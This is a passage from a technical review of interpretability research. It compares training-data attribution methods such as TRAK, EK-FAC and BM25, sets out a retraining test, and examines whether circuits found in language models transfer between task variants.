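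The gap between the documents that influence a model and those that state the relevant fact narrowed as models grew and trained for longer, but it probably does not close completely. Ruis and colleagues (2025) studied models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Sindlinger and colleagues report that, in that study, documents supporting a fact appeared among the 500 most influential in only 30 to 55% of cases. Ruis and colleagues conclude in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* that models reason by drawing on documents that show how to do something. This fits the grammar results, in which sentences without the tested construction helped the model learn it. Removing such documents and retraining would test this directly, but that is extremely expensive for models of this size.

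### Repeated facts and diluted scores

Gradient methods may also miss relevant documents because of how they calculate the score. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, investigated this with invented facts that a model could learn only from the researchers' own documents. In one task, a 4-billion-parameter model learned that each of 50 invented functions always returns a particular word. The researchers varied how many differently worded documents described each function. In some versions they added distractors, documents that copied the format of the test question but described irrelevant functions.

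Recall was the share of a fact's N documents that appeared among the N highest-ranked. With one document per fact, TRAK's recall was about 0.9 and EK-FAC's was 0.70. With 50 documents per fact, TRAK's fell below 0.1 and EK-FAC's fell to 0.45. Distractors reduced TRAK's recall to almost zero regardless of the number of documents per fact. BM25 did well throughout because each function had a unique name that appeared in both the question and the documents.

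If 50 documents state the same fact, any one of them matters little, so a low influence score for each could be correct. But the ranking should still place them above documents about other functions. Yu and colleagues traced the ranking failure to averaging over whole documents, which obscures the few tokens that provide evidence for the fact.

The ordinary loss makes this worse by shrinking the gradient on any token that the model already predicts confidently. Yu and colleagues replace −log p with the negative log-odds, −log[p/(1 − p)], where p is the probability of the correct token. The derivative of the first with respect to p is −1/p, and that of the second is −1/[p(1 − p)], so

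∇(ordinary loss) = (1 − p) × ∇(negative log-odds)

If the model gives the token a probability of 0.99, the ordinary gradient is a hundredth as long. The new loss restores the contribution of tokens the model has learned well, which are often the ones that state the fact.

In the version with distractors and 50 documents per fact, plain gradient dot products had a recall of 0.01. Counting only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens raised it to 0.30, changing the loss raised it to 0.35, and doing both raised it to 1.00.

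Chang and colleagues had attributed TRAK's failure at scale partly to its use of a similar margin. But TRAK also multiplies its scores by a factor that undoes much of the margin's effect on confident examples. Yu and colleagues drop that factor and apply the log-odds to each token separately.

Part of BM25's advantage in finding facts therefore came from how the gradient scores were designed. The new loss also helped on the 2022 benchmark, where it improved retraining results for TRAK, EK-FAC and dot products by up to 4.9 times. Counting only the top tokens suits facts that can be stated in a few words, but it may work poorly for properties spread throughout a text, such as style.

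### How far different measures agree

Retraining takes a lot of compute, so many studies compare the rankings of different methods instead. Anders and colleagues ranked 100,000 documents for each of 100 prompts, using EK-FAC influence and BM25. For OLMo2-1B, the two methods shared 11% of their top 100 documents, compared with 0.1% expected by chance. Without EK-FAC's curvature correction, the overlap fell to 1%.

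The researchers regard the rise from 1% to 11% as a sign that better influence estimates agree more with word overlap. The rise does not show that the corrected scores are more accurate, because the study included no retraining. Agreement might have risen because BM25 and the correction both emphasise what is rare. BM25 gives less weight to common words, and the correction gives less weight to directions that many training gradients share.

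Agreement was also asymmetric. Of BM25's top 100 documents, 34% were among the 1,000 most influential, while 28% of the 100 most influential were in BM25's top 1,000. Anders and colleagues suggest using BM25 to find candidates and influence to rank them, which can correct some of BM25's mistakes. For a prompt about opening locked doors, an irrelevant document about Scrum, a project management method, ranked third by BM25 and 9,772nd by influence. But reranking cannot recover documents that BM25 never retrieved, and by these figures even a list of 1,000 candidates would leave out 72% of the 100 most influential documents.

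Schoenegger and Roth compared 12 methods from four families: gradients, the model's internal activations, separate text embedding models, and word overlap. They fine-tuned seven models on each of five datasets and scored 1,000 training documents for each combination. In their most practical test, they gave a simple classifier one method's scores for two documents and had it predict which document another method would rank higher, a task where guessing would be right half the time.

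Accuracy was consistently above 75% only within a family. Between families, only the pairings of embeddings with word overlap exceeded 65%. The correlation between the complete rankings produced by gradients and embeddings was negligible. These patterns varied little across models and datasets, but all the models used low-rank adapters, so full gradients might give different results.

The researchers also read the nearest neighbours that four of the methods found for selected documents. BM25 often matched repeated instructions, such as the "persona" descriptions at the start of many prompts. Gradients and embeddings more often grouped documents by their structure or by the behaviour shown in the response. Gradients, activations and embeddings all sometimes placed refusals of unsafe requests near statements of the model's knowledge cutoff date. Their topics have little in common, but both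 types of example require a standard response about what the model will or can do.

Two methods can agree closely because they share a confound. For example, two gradient scores may both favour documents with the same answer format, and their agreement would then be no evidence about whether the content matters. Agreement between methods that use different information is more persuasive, but BM25 and influence can still agree because both respond to a rare name. Still, if BM25 reproduces a gradient ranking almost exactly, there is no need to compute the gradients for that task.

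If two methods disagree, one can't be used in place of the other, but the disagreement doesn't show which is wrong. Both may be right about different things. For example, BM25 found documents that stated a fact, while TrackStar found documents that affected the model's answer. Retraining can test which method better identifies the documents that the model's behaviour depends on.

### A minimal retraining test

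The following procedure combines the most useful controls from these experiments:

1. **Fix the prediction in advance.** Choose the behaviour, the score, the checkpoint and the number of examples to remove. Use one set of queries to compute the scores and a different set to test the retrained models.
2. **Build comparison groups of the same size.** Include random examples matched for length, source, word frequency and answer format, along with the top choices of BM25 and of a text embedding model. If activations are available, include their top choices too.
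3. **Retrain without each group.** Start from the same initial weights, keep the data in the same order and evaluate every model at the same point in training. Repeat everything with at least five seeds.
4. **Measure other behaviours as well.** A drop on the chosen behaviour means much more if unrelated behaviours barely change.

The test needs at least five seeds to make a chance result unlikely. If a score were no better than random selection, it would have an even chance of beating random selection on each seed, so the probability of it winning on all five would be 1/32, or about 3%. With three seeds, the probability would be 1/8.

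If removing the high-scoring examples weakens the behaviour more than removing random ones, but no more than removing the examples BM25 ranks highest, word overlap may be enough to explain the result. If it weakens the behaviour more than every alternative removal and leaves other behaviours unchanged, the behaviour depends on the high-scoring examples. If the behaviour doesn't weaken, the result is ambiguous, because the remaining data may contain the same information. Removing a larger group, or every example with the property, can help to resolve the ambiguity.

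The same procedure can test a cluster by removing half of its examples, retraining, and checking whether the loss on the other half rises more than the loss on examples from other clusters with the same answer format. Repeating the test with clusters from BM25 or text embeddings helps show whether the gradients contributed anything. If retraining the full model takes too much compute, a smaller model or a fine-tuning run can be used instead, though the result may not hold for the original model.

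## Testing whether similar examples share a mechanism

A retraining test shows which training data a model's answers depend on, but not which internal parts produce them. Suppose retraining without passages about Swedish writers weakens a model's answers about the birthplaces of both Astrid Lindgren and an invented person with a Swedish-sounding name. The model may have learned a fact about Lindgren from those passages and also learned to guess birthplaces from names. The two answers would then depend on the same data but come from different mechanisms. Retraining also produces a new network, while the question is usually about the existing one.

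A more direct test is to find the circuit behind the model's behaviour on one group of examples, switch off the rest of the network, and check whether the circuit transfers, meaning that it still reproduces the behaviour on another group. Adam and colleagues had no such evidence for their addition and division network.

### Finding a circuit and scoring it

Rai and colleagues ran this test on three language models. They treat a model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks (layers that process each position separately). Each edge carries the output of one node to the input of a later one. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges, and Llama-3.1-8B has about a million. In their main results, a circuit is the 5% of edges with the highest scores.

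To score the edges, they pair each prompt with a counterfactual version that removes the clue to the answer. One task uses prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". The counterfactual replaces the second "John" with an unrelated name. The most direct way to score an edge is to ablate it, which here means running the original prompt with that edge set to its value on the counterfactual. The score is how much the model's preference for the right name falls. This takes a separate run of the model for every edge.

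Edge attribution estimates all these effects at once. For each edge, it multiplies the change in the value the edge carries by the derivative of the model's preference with respect to that value. If the counterfactual lowers the value by 2, and the preference rises by 0.3 for each unit increase in the value, the estimated effect is −0.6. For their main results, Rai and colleagues average the derivative over several points between the two prompts, much as Marks and colleagues did for features.

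These are derivatives with respect to activations and not parameters, so results about edge attributions do not automatically apply to loss gradients.

Once they have a circuit, they measure its faithfulness:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

Here m is the average logit of the correct answer minus that of the counterfactual answer. G is the whole model, C is the model with every edge outside the circuit ablated, and ∅ is the model with every edge ablated. If m is 4 for the whole model, −1 with everything ablated and 3 for the circuit, the faithfulness is 4/5, or 0.8. The score exceeds 1 if m is higher for the circuit than for the whole model, and it is negative if m is lower for the circuit than with everything ablated.

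### One circuit can hide two mechanisms

Rai and colleagues first mixed two tasks that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct appears to solve differently. One was addition. In the other, the prompt lists which object is in which box, and the model has to name the contents of one box. They found a circuit for each task alone and another for an equal mixture of the two, using 600 prompts each time.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
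|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each task's circuit failed on the other task, but the circuit from the mixture was faithful to both. Of its edges, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit, and 2% in neither. The method had joined two mechanisms by averaging attributions over all the prompts.

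This does not happen with every mixture. With a cruder form of edge attribution, the circuit from the same mixture scored 0.71 on addition and only 0.08 on boxes. But it happens often enough that anyone testing a gradient cluster should find circuits on separate parts of it and test each circuit on the other parts.

### One task can need several circuits

The researchers then made 32 variants of four tasks by changing one feature at a time, such as the wording, the number of boxes or the kind of name. For each pair of variants, they tested each variant's circuit on the other's prompts. They counted a transfer as failed if the transferred circuit was less faithful than the circuit found on those prompts, by more than they would expect from resampling the test prompts.

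| Task | Transfers both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a sentence with the right name | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Naming the contents of a box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

A box's position in the list mattered a great deal in Qwen2.5-7B. The circuit from questions about the first of eight boxes scored 0.27 on questions about the last box, where the circuit from last-box questions scored 0.93. However, the last-box circuit also worked on questions about the first box.

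Circuits transferred both ways in fewer than a third of the pairs, though we would expect them to do so if each task had one mechanism. A circuit described as the way a model performs a task may therefore apply only to the kind of prompt that researchers used to find it. Task labels are a convenient standard for judging clusters, but given this result, a clustering that splits a task in two may be right.

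The 86 one-way results are harder to interpret. Rai and colleagues suggest that one mechanism may include the other, or that two distinct mechanisms may partly overlap. Some of the failures may simply reflect a poor circuit. On Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit from prompts with three boxes scored only 0.41 on its own prompts, and the circuits from all six other list lengths scored higher on those same prompts. The three-box circuit also fell well short on every other length, so all six pairs that include it count as one-way.

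The best evidence for different mechanisms comes from the seven pairs with no transfer in either direction, but some of those barely met that criterion. In one, a circuit fell short by 5.9 percentage points, just over the threshold of 5.3. The totals also depend heavily on the box task, which supplied 101 of the 136 pairs.

### Why overlap is a poor substitute

Comparing the lists of edges in two circuits is easier than running the transfer test, but in Rai and colleagues' results it did not distinguish pairs that transferred both ways from pairs that transferred one way. The usual measure of overlap is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way, and 0.45 for pairs that transferred neither way. Two halves of the same variant gave circuits with an overlap of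 only 0.58.

Two circuits can have few edges in common even when the examples are identical. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for a circuit that could complete the name task with every other edge set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96, yet both produced the right name every time. Chen and colleagues conclude that a task can have many valid circuits and that none of them is *the* mechanism.

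A search over so many edges may assemble a route that the whole network does not normally use. A circuit can therefore be sufficient for a group of examples without being what the network relies on for them. This makes successful transfer weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it first appears.

Overlap also depends on the method and on the size of the parts. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared circuits for six tasks in five models. Circuits found by two attribution methods for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while circuits found by one of those methods for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

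When circuits were made up of whole attention heads and MLP blocks, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. With individual neurons, the difference was 29.4 points. But the neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit, compared with 89% for heads and blocks. So almost any two examples can seem to share a mechanism when circuits are made up of heads and blocks, but almost none do when they are made up of neurons. Li and Subramani think the circuits of heads and blocks look alike partly because every task needs many of the same MLP blocks.

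A transfer test needs a circuit from an unrelated task as a baseline. In Rai and colleagues' experiments on Llama, the circuit for continuing repeated sequences scored 0.55 on addition, so a score of 0.55 between two groups of addition problems would be poor evidence that the groups share anything specific to addition.

Two examples that use the same edges may still use them differently. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt in the name task, along with the signals that make each attention head attend to a particular word. In GPT-2, the circuits fell into groups that depended on the order of the names. Rai and colleagues' results are consistent with this. On prompts that mention the giver first, the GPT-2 circuit from those prompts scored 0.85, while the circuit from prompts that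 mention the recipient first scored 0.52.

When Franco and colleagues gave models the task in several languages, the models reused many components but often sent language-specific signals between them. A transfer test could miss these differences because an edge left on carries whatever signal the new prompt produces.

### Grouping examples by edge attribution

Since one circuit can combine several mechanisms, Rai and colleagues propose grouping the examples before looking for circuits. For each example, they compute the attribution of every edge and keep the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total. They record which edges were kept as a list of ones and zeros, compress each list to 20 numbers, and cluster the results with k-means.

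When the data mixed different tasks, every cluster contained examples from only one task. On GPT-2, for instance, four clusters contained only name prompts and three contained only repeated sequences. Circuits from the name clusters were close to useless on nearly all the sequence prompts, and vice versa.

Separating variants of the same task was harder. The automatic rule for choosing the number of clusters produced far too many, so the researchers set the number to match the true number of variants. In the seven pairs with no transfer either way, the clusters separated the variants well, with all of the name prompts and 87 to 99% of the box prompts falling into clusters dominated by one variant. The circuits from these clusters gave less clear results. They divided cleanly between the two variants in four of the seven pairs, while circuits from random groups showed a division in two of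 those pairs. For the other 129 pairs, the clusters were not consistently better than random groups.

Rai and colleagues treat each cluster as a hypothesis to test with circuits rather than calling it a mechanism. They acknowledge that the method assumes attributions reflect the model's mechanism. Given the results within tasks, this caution seems right.

### Answers that mean the same thing

Cho, Roh and Kim (2026), in *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, studied whether examples with similar meanings are also processed similarly inside the model. They sampled 500 different answers from Qwen3-8B to each of 300 ambiguous questions and used a separate embedding model to represent each answer's meaning. They also computed an attribution vector for each answer, which records how much each internal feature active on the question raised, on average, the logits of the answer's tokens.

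They then chose clusters that minimise

H + β[γD₁ + (1 − γ)D₂]

where D₁ is the average squared distance between an answer's meaning and the centre of its cluster, and D₂ is the average distance for attributions. H is the entropy of the cluster sizes, which penalises having many clusters. Raising β produces more clusters, and γ sets the balance between meaning and attribution.

Meaning was a poor guide to attribution. With β at 1 and γ at 0.5, D₂ was 42.1 for clusters based only on meaning, 29.5 for a similar number of clusters based only on attributions, and 9.2 for the joint method. The joint method probably scored much better than attribution-only clustering partly because it directly minimises the distances in D₂, while k-means minimises squared distances. Comparing the meaning-only and attribution-only clusters is therefore fairer.

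Answers with different content were also grouped together. When asked who sang a particular song, the model named many different artists, but the three broadest clusters again followed the form of the answer more than its content. One contained long descriptions of a band, another contained short answers about a soloist with the song title in bold, and the third contained short answers about a soloist without a bold title.

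To test whether the attributions identified features that matter, Cho and colleagues took the most central answer in each cluster, selected its top five or ten features, and scaled them to between zero and twice their normal value. They then measured the effect on the logits of other answers in the cluster. The rank correlation between the strength of the change and its effect was 0.20 to 0.35 across settings, compared with −0.13 to 0.05 for clusters based only on meaning. The correlations of 0.20 to 0.35 are weak, but they are consistently positive and come from an intervention.

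The results show that answers with similar meanings can have different attributions, which is some evidence that the model computes them differently. However, all 500 answers in a comparison follow the same question, which the model processes before writing any of them, so the question's features have the same values for every answer. The attributions differ only because the derivatives start from different words and pass through different answer text, so paraphrasing an answer could also change its attributions. Cho and colleagues did not test whether a circuit for one answer reproduces another.

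### Whether similar gradients imply a shared circuit

Examples with similar gradients can use different circuits, and examples with dissimilar gradients can share one. To illustrate the first case, suppose that two true/false questions both use a late part of the network to write "True", but each uses its own earlier part to work out the answer. If we summarise each gradient by one number for the late part and one for each earlier part, the gradients might be (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1). Their cosine similarity is 0.9, yet a circuit found on one question would omit the earlier part that the other needs.

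This case is only a possibility, but it is plausible because Kim and colleagues found that gradients follow answer format. They did not compare circuits. The nearest case in Rai and colleagues' results concerns edge attributions in Llama. Clustering these attributions failed to separate box prompts punctuated with commas from those punctuated with full stops, but the full-stop circuit scored 0.47 on the comma prompts, compared with 0.65 for the comma circuit. The comma circuit did transfer to the full-stop prompts, so the two variants may still share most of a mechanism.

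The opposite failure also occurs, since examples that share a circuit can have different loss gradients. Relabelling an example in a two-class network reverses its gradient without changing anything the network computes. Edge attributions on GPT-2 and Llama provide a less artificial case. Sequences that the model could continue by matching one earlier name formed a cluster almost separate from sequences that required matching more names. Yet the circuits transferred both ways in every pair, so the difference in attributions did not require a different circuit, at least at this level of detail.

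Splitting a group is therefore no safer than merging two. If the circuit found for each of two gradient clusters also works on the other, and a circuit from an unrelated task does not work equally well, the researcher should consider merging the clusters.

### Checking gradients with gradients

There is a circularity in using edge attributions to confirm groups based on gradients, because both depend on the backpropagated error. For a layer with weights W, input activations a and backpropagated error d, the weight gradient is daᵀ. The derivative with respect to the activations is Wᵀd, and edge attribution multiplies this kind of derivative by a change in activation. The error starts from a difference between two logits in edge attribution and from p − e in the loss gradient. Both starting points depend on the correct answer, so both methods may group two examples whose errors are similar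 only because they share an answer token.

The problem is worse if the same attributions produce both the clusters and the circuits, as in Rai and colleagues' method. The faithfulness score comes from running the model with edges ablated, so it isn't circular. But the choice of edges to test still depends on the gradients, and any error in the approximation can affect the clusters and their circuits in the same way.

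Direct ablation is the independent check, since it measures the effect of each edge without using derivatives. Rai and colleagues could afford it only on GPT-2, where it supported two of their findings. A circuit from a mixture of name prompts and repeated sequences scored 0.84 and 0.46 on the two tasks, while each task's own circuit scored 0.14 or less on the other. Circuits for prompts with ordinary names and prompts with labels such as "Person X" again failed to transfer either way:

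| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on ordinary names | Faithfulness on letter labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary names | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| Letter labels | 0.65 | 0.90 |

These experiments test the circuits but not the clusters, which came from gradient-based attributions. For a larger model, a researcher could ablate whole heads and MLP blocks one at a time and compare which examples the model does worse on after each ablation. The models that Li and Subramani studied have between 234 and 1,188 of these components, so this is feasible for a few hundred examples. Ablating one component at a time can miss a component if another takes over its role, as backup heads do in GPT-2, so the researcher should also ablate components in groups.
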